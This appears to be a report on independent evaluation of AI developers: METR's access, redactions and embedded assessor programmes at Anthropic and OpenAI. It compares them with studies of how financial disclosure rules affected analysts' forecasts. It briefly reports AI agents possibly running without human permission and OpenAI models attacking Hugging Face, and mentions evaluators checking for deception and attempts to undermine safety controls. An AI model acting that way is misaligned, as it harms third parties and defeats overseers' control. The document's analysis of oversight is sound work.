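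In all three reviews whose conclusions appear here, including the November one described below, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict of low risk but criticised its reasoning. An independent assessor would do this if Anthropic was right each time, and so would an assessor who felt free to criticise the reasoning but not the verdict. Without outcomes to check, we can't tell from the reviews alone which explanation is right, though METR's account of another project gives some idea of the pressures.

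### What METR agreed to in its pilot

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could on a small scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the terms. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's summary of what they provided does not mention the weights or training data that the successful teams had in the hidden-objective experiment.

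METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft for information only a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments.

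Any company could leave unannounced until it approved the use of its information. Four companies appear in the report, and if a fifth had joined and left, nobody outside would know. Outsiders can't apply the previous section's reasoning about silence here, because a silent exit hides even the fact that the company had something to publish.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the report only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

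METR was frank about why it had accepted these terms. It said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

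Any careful researcher drops claims that are weak and beside the point, but METR may have applied a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, as the analysts in Ke and Yu's study seem to have done with their forecasts. Those analysts never told their clients, whereas METR's disclosure lets readers guess the direction of any bias, though not its size. METR stands by its conclusions. The lack of comparisons between the four companies is a bigger problem for readers, since a regulator or investor would most like to know which was worst.

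### When most of the evidence is redacted

In its closest look at a single developer, METR had a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

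METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

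The redactions matter because the published evidence is weak on its own. The main evidence is that a score combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only one source of uncertainty. Estimates under other reasonable assumptions range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A reader with only these numbers could believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR is more confident in "about twice", partly because of evidence that nobody else can check, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

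Access revealed something that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed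 Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Working among a company's staff can also expose an assessor to their enthusiasm. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and made an overall estimate of only two times, so it avoided the mistake of an analyst who takes managers' confidence at face value.

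### The terms announced in October and November 2026

Outside evaluators had by then started to work on developers' premises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems in March as the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems. The next was a six-day investigation at OpenAI after its models attacked another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, couldn't question the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

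The chief executives of both companies then promised more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

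Good access does not guarantee tough judgment, as the comparison with bank examiners shows. Gallemore's study of American banks before and after 2007 suggested that regulators who knew the true condition of weak banks sometimes left them open. Those regulators had the power to close a bank and a reason to fear a panic if they did. METR's staff have neither, so the main thing they can threaten is publication.

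OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside them). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. They will study training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits on what they can see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests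 catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but said the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI says the programme fulfils a different commitment, the White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with independent evaluators, and Mowshowitz thinks it may well do so.

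| Assessment | What the assessors could use | What the developer could do to the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers, February–March 2026 | Best internal models with raw chains of thought; non-public information | Withhold its own non-public information, or leave silently; no approval of the final report |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Veto it or redact any part; Anthropic redacted nothing |
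| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models | Redact any non-public information; Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review, though it did not. They made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and altered no conclusions. But they described the review as fairly lightweight and had worked from a single document, so they had little sensitive information to reveal. Anthropic removed far more from the assessment by the November assessors, who had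 seen far more material. As evaluators get deeper access, we should expect a growing share of their best evidence to be unpublishable, even if developers' intentions don't change.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Contracts set what an evaluator may see, but much of what evaluators learn comes from conversations with staff. On 9 October 2026, a week before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

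The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

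Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the evidence is about confidential information. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, whoever received them. But the effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on the answer. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with METR may say less in the next interview, and an evaluator would struggle to notice the omissions. The protocols that OpenAI published five weeks later include a section on discussions with employees. Staff will probably judge that section by what happens to the first person who tells an assessor something embarrassing.

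### The developers' case for limits

Some of the information evaluators see would be dangerous if stolen, and their systems give thieves another way to reach it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and ran up a large bill on it. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

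This is an argument for having evaluators work on site rather than for keeping them out. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can control sensitive material better in its own offices than elsewhere, though evaluators on site also come across more secrets by accident. The paper's suggested remedies include supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take home and requiring a cooling-off period before they can work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues also mention developers' fear that evaluators will find something that brings a lawsuit or a scandal. That fear is understandable, but for the public, the chance of such findings is a reason to have evaluators.

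The trade-secret argument for redaction is harder to dismiss. METR accepted in 2025 that the details Anthropic had removed would plausibly have helped its competitors. By November 2026 there was a further argument, that publishing a developer's methods for speeding up AI research could help other laboratories go faster too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this argument while acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. People who think AI is advancing too quickly have reason to take it seriously, but it also serves the commercial interests of a company with competitors.

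Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the opposing case. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because companies mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents. She also thinks publication would make it much easier for outsiders to tell competent, hard-hitting evaluators from friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

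The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different information. Publishing how a developer's monitors failed helps competitors be safer, while publishing how it trains models faster helps them race. Letting developers redact only the second kind of information would address most of McCandlish's concern and still give Cotra most of what she wants. But evidence about research speed falls into both categories, because the details that would convince a sceptic that Anthropic has doubled its pace may also show competitors how it did so.

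Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They also want evaluators to be able to raise serious concerns with the developer's board, which would let them act on a finding they can't publish. METR already met part of this standard in its November report by stating which missing evidence mattered.

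Another safeguard would be to let a second evaluator see the same confidential evidence and publish its own assessment. Researchers can spot a biased stock analyst because other analysts forecast the same company's earnings. OpenAI has given four assessors access, but the two whose plans are described above have different jobs, so neither is set up to check the other. At Anthropic, the public has only METR's interpretation of the evidence behind "about twice as fast".

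## Which disclosure requirements made analysts more accurate?

A disclosure requirement gives evidence to everybody, including the analysts whom managers would rather not talk to, while private access gives it only to a few chosen assessors. Researchers have studied how forecasts changed after several disclosure requirements took effect, and in some cases they have good evidence that the rule itself made analysts more accurate.

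### How to tell whether a rule worked

Comparing forecasts from before and after a rule is not enough. Analysts' errors shrink in calm years and grow in recessions, whatever the law says. Researchers therefore look for companies that the rule did not bind, and subtract the change in their errors:

effect of the rule = change in errors at newly bound companies − change in errors at other companies

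Suppose analysts' average error falls from 10 cents a share to 7 at companies newly subject to a disclosure rule, and from 10 cents to 9 at other companies. Errors at the first group would probably have fallen by 1 cent without the rule, so researchers attribute the other 2 cents to it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The subtraction is valid only if, without the rule, both groups' errors would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two groups' errors moved together in the years before the rule. Even if they did, something other than the rule may have affected the groups differently later. For example, a government that demands more disclosure often polices companies' accounts more strictly at the same time, and the estimate would include the effects of both. Companies may also prepare early, so that some of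 the effect falls in the "before" period. Finally, the rule may affect the comparison group, because analysts can use one company's new figures to forecast a competitor's results. This makes the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

Forecast errors can also shrink without any analyst knowing more. A rule that changes how companies calculate their earnings may make reported earnings easier to predict. Average accuracy also rises if the weakest forecasters stop covering a company. Comparing the same analyst's forecasts for the same company before and after the change removes the effect of analysts leaving, but not the effect of the new earnings calculation.

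### Free filings in the United States

The best test is still the randomly assigned change in investors' access to company filings. American listed companies already had to send annual and quarterly reports to the SEC, but on paper. Investors could read them at SEC reading rooms in New York, Chicago or Washington, or pay a data company for them. According to Chang and colleagues, one such company would have charged $145 in page fees alone for Ford's 1994 annual report.

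In April 1993 the SEC began moving companies onto EDGAR, its electronic filing system, in ten waves that ended in May 1996. It put many of the largest companies in the first waves but otherwise assigned companies at random. At first the move changed only how companies delivered their reports. On 17 January 1994, New York University put the filings online for free, with money from the National Science Foundation. Filings from companies in later waves went online as soon as those companies joined.

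Chang and colleagues matched 2,158 companies whose filings had just gone online with 2,158 similar companies whose filings had not. Analysts changed their behaviour in six ways, relative to the comparison group:

| What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Analysts following the company | 7% fewer |
| Optimism of forecasts for the next quarter | 51% lower |
| Errors in forecasts for the next quarter | 24% smaller |
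| Disagreement between analysts | 12% lower for the next quarter, 16% lower for the year |
| Boldness, meaning how far an analyst departs from the others | 20% lower for the next quarter, 22% lower for the year |
| Effect of forecasts on the share price | 11% smaller |

The same analyst became less optimistic and more accurate about the same company once its filings were online, so the improvement did not come only from weak analysts leaving.

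The size of these declines fits the explanation that analysts exaggerated less because clients could check their forecasts. Before the change, forecasts for the next quarter were too high by 0.007 on average, on the scale that Chang and colleagues use, and the average error in either direction was 0.012. Optimism then fell by about 0.0036 and the average error by about 0.003, so the fall in optimism was large enough to account for the whole improvement in accuracy.

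Chang and colleagues tested this explanation against the alternative that analysts had lacked the filings themselves. If analysts had lacked the filings, those at small brokers should have improved most, because their employers were the least likely to pay for a data service. All sixteen versions of the test gave estimates in the opposite direction, but only six of the estimates were statistically significant. The analysts who changed most were those with the highest professional rankings, who had more reputation to lose, and those whose brokers served ordinary investors, who had found filings hardest to get. Analysts whose employers had recently sold shares or bonds for the company also seemed to change more, but only one of the four estimates was statistically significant.

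Companies in the first four waves started filing electronically before anyone could read the filings on the internet, and analysts changed their forecasts only when the filings went online. Chang and colleagues also found no sign that companies became more profitable, disclosed more or managed their earnings differently.

The change also reduced the number of analysts following each company and the attention investors paid to those who remained. Still, investors seem to have been better informed overall, because share prices moved less when companies announced their earnings. It is less clear how far the results apply to big companies. So many large companies joined in the first two waves that few were left for comparison, and the companies in the study had an average market value of $199 million, compared with $861 million for listed companies generally. Small companies probably gave analysts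 more room to exaggerate, so Chang and colleagues warn that their estimates may be too high for the average company.

### Business registers in the European Union

The EU also made existing accounts easier to get, and in that case analysts do seem to have learned something. Most companies are not listed on a stock exchange, but they supply, buy from and compete with companies that are. EU countries already required many unlisted companies to file accounts, but these were inconvenient to get. In Britain a reader had to visit or write to the national register, and German companies filed paper copies with local courts. A 2003 directive required every EU country to keep these filings in a central electronic register. Countries opened their registers at different times between 1999 and 2018.

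*Private Firm Information Dissemination and Analysts' Public Firm Forecast Accuracy* measures how opening registers of private-company information affected forecasts for listed companies, whose own filings were already easy to find. The study covers 113,684 company-years from 2000 to 2019 and compares countries that had opened a register with countries that had not, including some outside the EU. Forecast errors fell by about 20% more where a register had opened. A stricter test, using only the years close to each opening and cleaner comparison groups, found falls of 22% to 33%. Forecast errors in the groups had moved together before the registers opened, and the result also holds within the EU alone.

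Analysts use the accounts of unlisted companies. In a 2024 report on Dunelm, a British retailer, for example, the bank UBS combined figures from listed and unlisted companies to estimate the size of the market. Analysts' accuracy improved more where the researchers could identify a listed company's unlisted customers or competitors, and where unlisted companies in the industry disclosed more. The evidence on suppliers was weaker.

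The accounts of unlisted companies helped most when they appeared early in the listed company's financial year, while analysts could still use them. By the study's estimates, errors fell by about 25% for listed companies whose unlisted peers published early and by about 17% for the others.

As in the United States, the number of analysts fell. Once investors could judge unlisted companies more easily, private equity funds invested more in them and less in listed companies. Listed companies raised less money, investors traded their shares less, and fewer analysts followed them. Forecasts improved even where the number of analysts fell most, though by less. An earlier American study that the researchers cite found the opposite pattern, with less accurate forecasts in industries where unlisted companies were more prominent. But it compared industries in a single year, so it couldn't separate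 the effect of disclosure from other differences between them.

### Results by line of business

A company that sells software and printers can report one profit figure for both or a separate figure for each. Accountants call the separately reported parts segments. A 1976 rule, which the SEC later added to its own requirements, required American companies to report results by industry but let them largely decide what counted as an industry. IBM, for example, reported its whole business as one industry.

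After years of lobbying by analysts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, replaced this rule in 1997 with SFAS 131. The new rule required companies to report the same divisions that their managers used to run the business, and IBM went from reporting one segment to reporting seven.

Disclosing sales by line of business could help a forecaster. Suppose a company with sales of $100 million describes itself as a software business, and software sales are growing by 20% a year. The obvious forecast for next year is $120 million. If the company then reveals that half its sales come from printers, a business shrinking by 10% a year, the forecast becomes $60 million for software plus $45 million for printers, or $105 million.

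Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, measured what SFAS 131 revealed by making mechanical forecasts based on the industries of a company's segments. The rule required companies to restate earlier years, so the same year's results existed in both the old and the new form. They collected the restated figures by hand and made one forecast from each version. The gap between the two forecasts came from the reporting rule, not from a change in the business. They dropped the fifth of their original sample whose totals had changed for other reasons, such as a merger, and kept 2,999 companies.

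The share of companies reporting more than one segment rose from 22% to 40%, and no company in the sample went from several segments to one. Errors in analysts' earnings forecasts then fell significantly at companies whose number of segments had changed. Berger and Hann also cite Venkataraman (2001), which supplies the comparison group the method needs. It found that accuracy improved more at companies whose number of segments had changed than at those whose segments stayed the same.

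Analysts already knew some of what the rule revealed, perhaps from managers. Their forecasts leaned toward the new figures even before those figures came out. Their errors fell afterwards, which suggests that they had missed much of the rest.

The information that outsiders had missed was more often bad news than good. Berger and Hann tested a strategy of buying shares when the new segment figures implied higher earnings than the old ones, and betting against shares when they implied lower earnings. They found that investors had not fully allowed for the hidden information a year before it came out, with some evidence that investors knew less of the bad news than of the good. Companies that turned out to be more diversified, or to move more money between divisions, also had larger cuts in their mechanical earnings forecasts. These companies had been using the freedom in the old rule to hide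 information that would have lowered outsiders' expectations.

The rule may also have changed how companies behaved. Companies with more cross-division transfers to reveal cut those transfers more in the year before their first report under the rule. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from companies becoming easier to forecast. The cuts were arguably a benefit, since the rule's supporters had hoped that disclosure would make managers answer for such transfers.

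SFAS 131 also had critics. It did not define segment profit, and it let companies calculate the figures as they did internally. Analysts could see more clearly how each company worked but found it harder to compare one company's software division with another's. Later studies disagree about how much the extra detail helped.

### Common accounting standards

European countries instead moved towards comparability. Since 2005 the EU has required listed companies to prepare their group accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a shared set of accounting rules that replaced different national ones.

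The EU required almost all listed companies to adopt IFRS at once, so researchers had trouble finding a comparison group. *The Effect of Mandatory IFRS Adoption on Financial Analysts' Information Environment* (Byard, Li and Yu, 2011) used companies that had voluntarily switched at least two years earlier. These companies faced the same economy and new laws, but the requirement did not change their accounts.

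Relative to this group, analysts' errors and disagreement fell only at companies in countries where the old national rules differed a lot from IFRS and accounting rules were strictly enforced. The first condition is unsurprising, because a company whose accounts barely change gives analysts nothing new. The second suggests that a company with weak supervision can adopt the new standards on paper and go on reporting much as before. In countries with weak enforcement and very different old rules, forecasts improved more for companies that had their own reasons to be transparent.

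Horton, Serafeim and Serafeim (2013), in *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Improve the Information Environment?*, measured how far each company's results under IFRS differed from its results under the old rules. Analysts' errors fell at companies that had to switch, and fell more where the difference was larger. They also fell a little, though less reliably, at companies that had switched voluntarily years before. Those companies' reporting had not changed, so any gain presumably came from analysts being able to compare them with more companies. If so, Byard and colleagues' estimates are probably too low, because their comparison group also benefited.

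*Analyst Following and Forecast Accuracy after Mandated IFRS Adoptions* (Tan, Wang and Welker, 2011) compared foreign and local analysts after countries required companies to switch to International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The switch attracted more foreign analysts, especially those who already had experience with IFRS or whose own countries were switching at the same time, and foreign analysts became more accurate. Local analysts did not, perhaps because they already knew how to read accounts prepared under their own country's old rules.

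IFRS also changed how companies calculated earnings, so it altered the number analysts were trying to predict. Managers can make earnings easier to predict by manipulating them, but Horton and colleagues report that their result held up in tests for this. The difference between foreign and local analysts is also reassuring, because local analysts should have improved too if earnings had simply become easier to predict.

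### Loan detail from European banks

In 2007, outsiders judging European banks had few details about the loans behind each bank's totals. Basel II, an international agreement that European banks widely adopted in 2008, gave them more, at least for some banks. Regulators make banks hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their loans. Under Basel II, a bank can measure that risk with its own models if its supervisor approves. It must then publish more about its lending, including estimates of how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. Banks that use the advanced version of the models also publish the loss rates on loans that have already gone bad, and break their loans down by industry and region.

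Banks can use the same models to mislead outsiders. A bank that underestimates the risk of its loans needs less capital, and several studies have found that some banks did this. The rule could therefore have made banks either easier or harder to judge.

Bruno, Marino and Nocera (2020), in *Internal Ratings, Non-Performing Loans, and Bank Opacity*, studied 43 large listed banks in 17 European countries from 2008 to 2015, including some whose troubles were discussed earlier, such as Dexia, Deutsche Bank and Monte dei Paschi. Analysts made smaller errors and disagreed less about banks that put more of their lending under their own models. The effect was clearest for the advanced models and for loans to companies, which are harder for outsiders to assess than standard loans such as mortgages.

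By their estimate, a bank that put about 30 percentage points more of its lending under the advanced models had forecast errors lower by 89% of the average. That is too large to take at face value, because the 30 points reflect how much banks differed from each other, while the estimate relies on changes within each bank over time, which were probably smaller.

Bruno and colleagues conclude that adopting the models did not matter and that only wider use did. However, 34 of the 43 banks used the models throughout the period, seven never did, and only two started partway through. Because the method compares each bank with itself over time, the finding that adoption made no difference rests on those two banks and is very weak evidence either way.

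The study also can't properly compare banks before and after they adopted the models, because most had already started using them by 2008. Banks applied for approval and chose where to start, so those that expanded their use of the models quickly may have been becoming easier to forecast anyway. To reduce this problem, Bruno and colleagues predicted each bank's use of the models from how much other banks in the same country used them. The effect on disagreement remained statistically significant, but the effect on errors did not.

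Bruno and colleagues also asked why forecasts were better. If the models had improved banks' risk management, earnings should have become steadier, and managers should have had less scope to adjust the money they set aside for bad loans. Neither happened, but banks that used the models more did publish longer risk reports. The researchers infer that the extra disclosure helped analysts, although page count is a crude measure of information.

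The result most relevant to hidden losses concerns troubled loans, which normally make a bank harder to forecast. This effect faded as the advanced models covered more of a bank's lending, and it was no longer clearly detectable once they covered about a fifth. The models helped analysts less at banks that started the period with little capital, which had the strongest reason to understate their risks, and may not have helped at all at the weakest of them.

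### Reports on social and environmental matters

Companies also publish reports on matters outside their accounts, such as pollution or the treatment of workers. In *Nonfinancial Disclosure and Analyst Forecast Accuracy*, Dhaliwal, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2012) used data from 31 countries and found that analysts' forecast errors were smaller for companies that published separate social-responsibility reports. The link was stronger in countries where a company's treatment of workers, customers and the public was more likely to affect its profits.

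Those reports were voluntary, so this is not evidence about a requirement, and it has the same weakness as the earlier comparisons between companies that chose how much to disclose. *Corporate Social Responsibility Report Narratives and Analyst Forecast Accuracy* (Muslu, Mutlu and colleagues, 2019) scored the reports on tone, readability, length, use of numbers and attention to different time periods. Analysts' forecasts were more accurate for companies whose reports scored well. Forecasts for companies whose reports scored badly were no more accurate than those for companies that published none. This suggests that a report's content matters, not just its publication, but a company that writes clearly about its social record may also be clear about its finances.

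Making such reports compulsory removes much of this problem because companies no longer choose whether to publish. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2021), in the working paper *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*, examined countries that required companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters. Analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate and closer together after the requirement took effect. The version published in 2024 concentrates on how easily investors could trade the shares. Trading became easier, especially where the government imposed the rule and did not let companies explain themselves instead of complying. This is better evidence than the voluntary reports provide, but countries choose when to pass such laws, often as part of wider reforms.

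### What the successful rules have in common

Rules helped most where they changed what outsiders could see. IFRS improved forecasts most where the old national rules had been very different, SFAS 131 at companies whose reported segments changed, and the EU's registers where unlisted companies mattered to the company being forecast. Requiring companies to disclose what analysts already know should therefore do little for accuracy. American investors gained from free filings because, unlike most analysts, they had previously lacked easy access to filings.

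Enforcement and managers' motives mattered where researchers could test them. IFRS worked better in countries that strictly enforced accounting rules, and the banks' loan disclosures worked less well at banks with a reason to understate their risks. The American studies provide little evidence about enforcement, because one regulator supervised all the companies in them.

A disclosure rule does not seem to need a standard format to make analysts more accurate. IFRS helped partly by making companies' accounts comparable, but analysts still became more accurate under SFAS 131, which gave up some comparability.

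Like the studies of European bank forecasts, these studies measure the size of analysts' errors, not whether forecast revisions predicted those errors. They therefore show that some rules reduced the harm done by opacity, but not that analysts underreacted less.

| Rule | What it made public | Effect on forecasts | When it worked best, and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free online filings, US, 1994–1996 (Chang and colleagues) | Nothing new; existing filings became free to read | Next-quarter errors 24% smaller and optimism 51% lower; 7% fewer analysts | Highly ranked analysts and brokers serving ordinary investors; mostly small companies |
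| Electronic business registers, EU, from 1999 (*Private Firm Information Dissemination*) | Existing accounts of unlisted companies, in one place | Errors about 20% smaller for listed companies | Listed companies with unlisted customers or competitors; smaller gains where analysts left |
| SFAS 131, US, from 1998 (Berger and Hann) | Results for each division, as managers see them | Errors fell significantly | Companies whose number of reported segments changed; analysts already knew part |
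| IFRS, EU, from 2005 (Byard and colleagues; Horton and colleagues; Tan and colleagues) | Accounts prepared under common rules | Errors and disagreement fell | Strict enforcement and very different old rules; foreign analysts gained, local ones did not |
| Loan detail from banks using their own risk models, Europe, 2008–2015 (Bruno and colleagues) | Default and loss estimates; more detail under advanced models | Errors and disagreement lower as banks used the models more | Advanced models and company loans; weak or absent at banks with little capital; no clean before-and-after test |
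| Social-responsibility reports, 31 countries, voluntary (Dhaliwal and colleagues; Muslu and colleagues) | Social and environmental record | Smaller errors | Only reports that scored well; companies chose whether to publish |
| Compulsory sustainability reports, many countries (Krueger and colleagues) | Environmental, social and governance record | Smaller errors and less disagreement | Government rules without opt-outs did most for share trading; not tested for forecasts |

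## Which disclosure requirements did little or made things worse?

The rules that made analysts more accurate gave outsiders new facts or easier access to old ones. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the SEC adopted in 2000, stopped chosen analysts from hearing important news before everyone else, and researchers disagree about whether forecasts suffered. Two later American rules required companies to disclose more. One makes banks estimate all future losses on their loans, and analysts became worse at forecasting the resulting figure. The other makes companies describe their risks in words, which has given investors some information but also produced a lot of standard text.

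### An end to private tips

Under Regulation Fair Disclosure, a company that gives an analyst important news must give it to everyone at the same time, or within 24 hours if the disclosure was accidental. The SEC wanted to treat investors equally, not to improve forecasts. Analysts' trade groups warned that forecasts would get worse because managers would say less.

Many analysts thought managers said less after the rule. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2002) cites a survey in which 80% of analysts said they had regularly received guidance about coming earnings before the rule, and 80% said such guidance had since become scarcer. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2002) found that analysts' forecasts and recommendations moved share prices by 32% less in the year after the rule took effect on 23 October 2000 than in the year before. The size of the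 fall varied with characteristics of brokers and shares that had been linked to private tips before the rule, which suggests that analysts had lost some of their private information.

Analysts could still have made up for this loss by doing more of their own research, and companies by publishing more. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) found no reliable change in the size of analysts' errors or in how much analysts disagreed, and found that companies published many more of their own forecasts.

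Agrawal and Chadha found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate. They compared each analyst's forecasts for the same company in the three quarters after the rule and in the same quarters of earlier years. In their pooled estimate for early forecasts, the average error rose by 0.6% of the share price, or 30 cents on a $50 share. The error rose much more at small companies and did not rise in industries such as energy and healthcare.

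The median error of the consensus forecast rose in three of the six periods studied and fell in the other three. The typical company's forecast error therefore changed little, and a minority of very bad forecasts probably raised the average.

### Why the studies disagree

The American economy was slowing when the rule took effect, and a recession began in March 2001. Sudden drops in earnings are hard to forecast under any rule, so the results depend on how researchers adjust for the downturn.

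Mohanram and Sunder (2006), in *How has regulation FD affected the operations of financial analysts?*, found that analysts put more effort into their own research after Regulation FD. In an earlier article on this work, they compared forecasts from November 2000 to June 2001 with forecasts for the same companies a year earlier, and found that the average error rose from 4.9 to 6.2 cents a share. Once they allowed for the unexpected fall in earnings, the rule no longer had a significant effect.

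Agrawal and Chadha also tried to separate the rule's effect from the downturn's. The estimated effect barely shrank when they controlled for companies that made losses and those whose earnings had halved. They also found that errors had increased in the last quarter of 2000, before the recession, including in several industries whose profits had not dropped much. But a yes-or-no indicator for halved earnings treats a fall of 55% the same as a fall of 95%, so the estimate may still include some of the downturn's effect.

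A longer sample should help, because the recession lasted only eight months. *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006) used nearly ten years of quarterly forecasts and still found that accuracy fell, mainly for early forecasts and smaller companies. Analysts also disagreed more, and the increase grew over time, which a short recession can't easily explain. But regulators changed the rules on analysts' conflicts of interest in 2002 and 2003, and a long sample may also pick up the effects of those changes.

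Other studies of Regulation FD found similar changes. *Regulation fair disclosure and earnings information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) found more disagreement among analysts, and *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD on Analysts' Forecast Accuracy* (Findlay and Mathew, 2006) found lower forecast accuracy overall.

| Study | Forecasts compared | Accuracy after the rule | Disagreement after the rule |
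|---|---|---|---|
| Heflin and colleagues | Early quarters after the rule | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Mohanram and Sunder | Eight months, against the same months a year earlier | Worse, but not after allowing for the downturn | Higher, before allowing for the downturn |
| Agrawal and Chadha | Three quarters, against several earlier years | Worse, most of all at small companies | Higher overall, though simple averages were mixed |
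| Agrawal and colleagues | Nearly ten years | Worse for early forecasts and small companies | Higher, and growing |

A modest loss of accuracy at small companies fits these results better than general harm or no harm. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) reviewed the research in *Regulation FD* and similarly concluded that outsiders were no worse informed about the average company, but that less information reached the market about small and high-technology companies. They also noted that managers still give chosen analysts minor details in private, which may be why the analysts Brown and colleagues surveyed more than a decade after the rule highly valued phone calls with managers.

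The rule also seems to have reduced the advantage of well-connected analysts. Mohanram and Sunder ranked analysts by their accuracy from 1997 to 1999. In the months before the rule, the quarter of analysts ranked least accurate made errors more than 50% larger than the quarter ranked most accurate. After the rule, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The most accurate analysts had been more likely to work for large brokers, or for the bank that had managed the company's share sale. Findlay and Mathew likewise found that working for a large broker and long experience covering a company no longer predicted accuracy.

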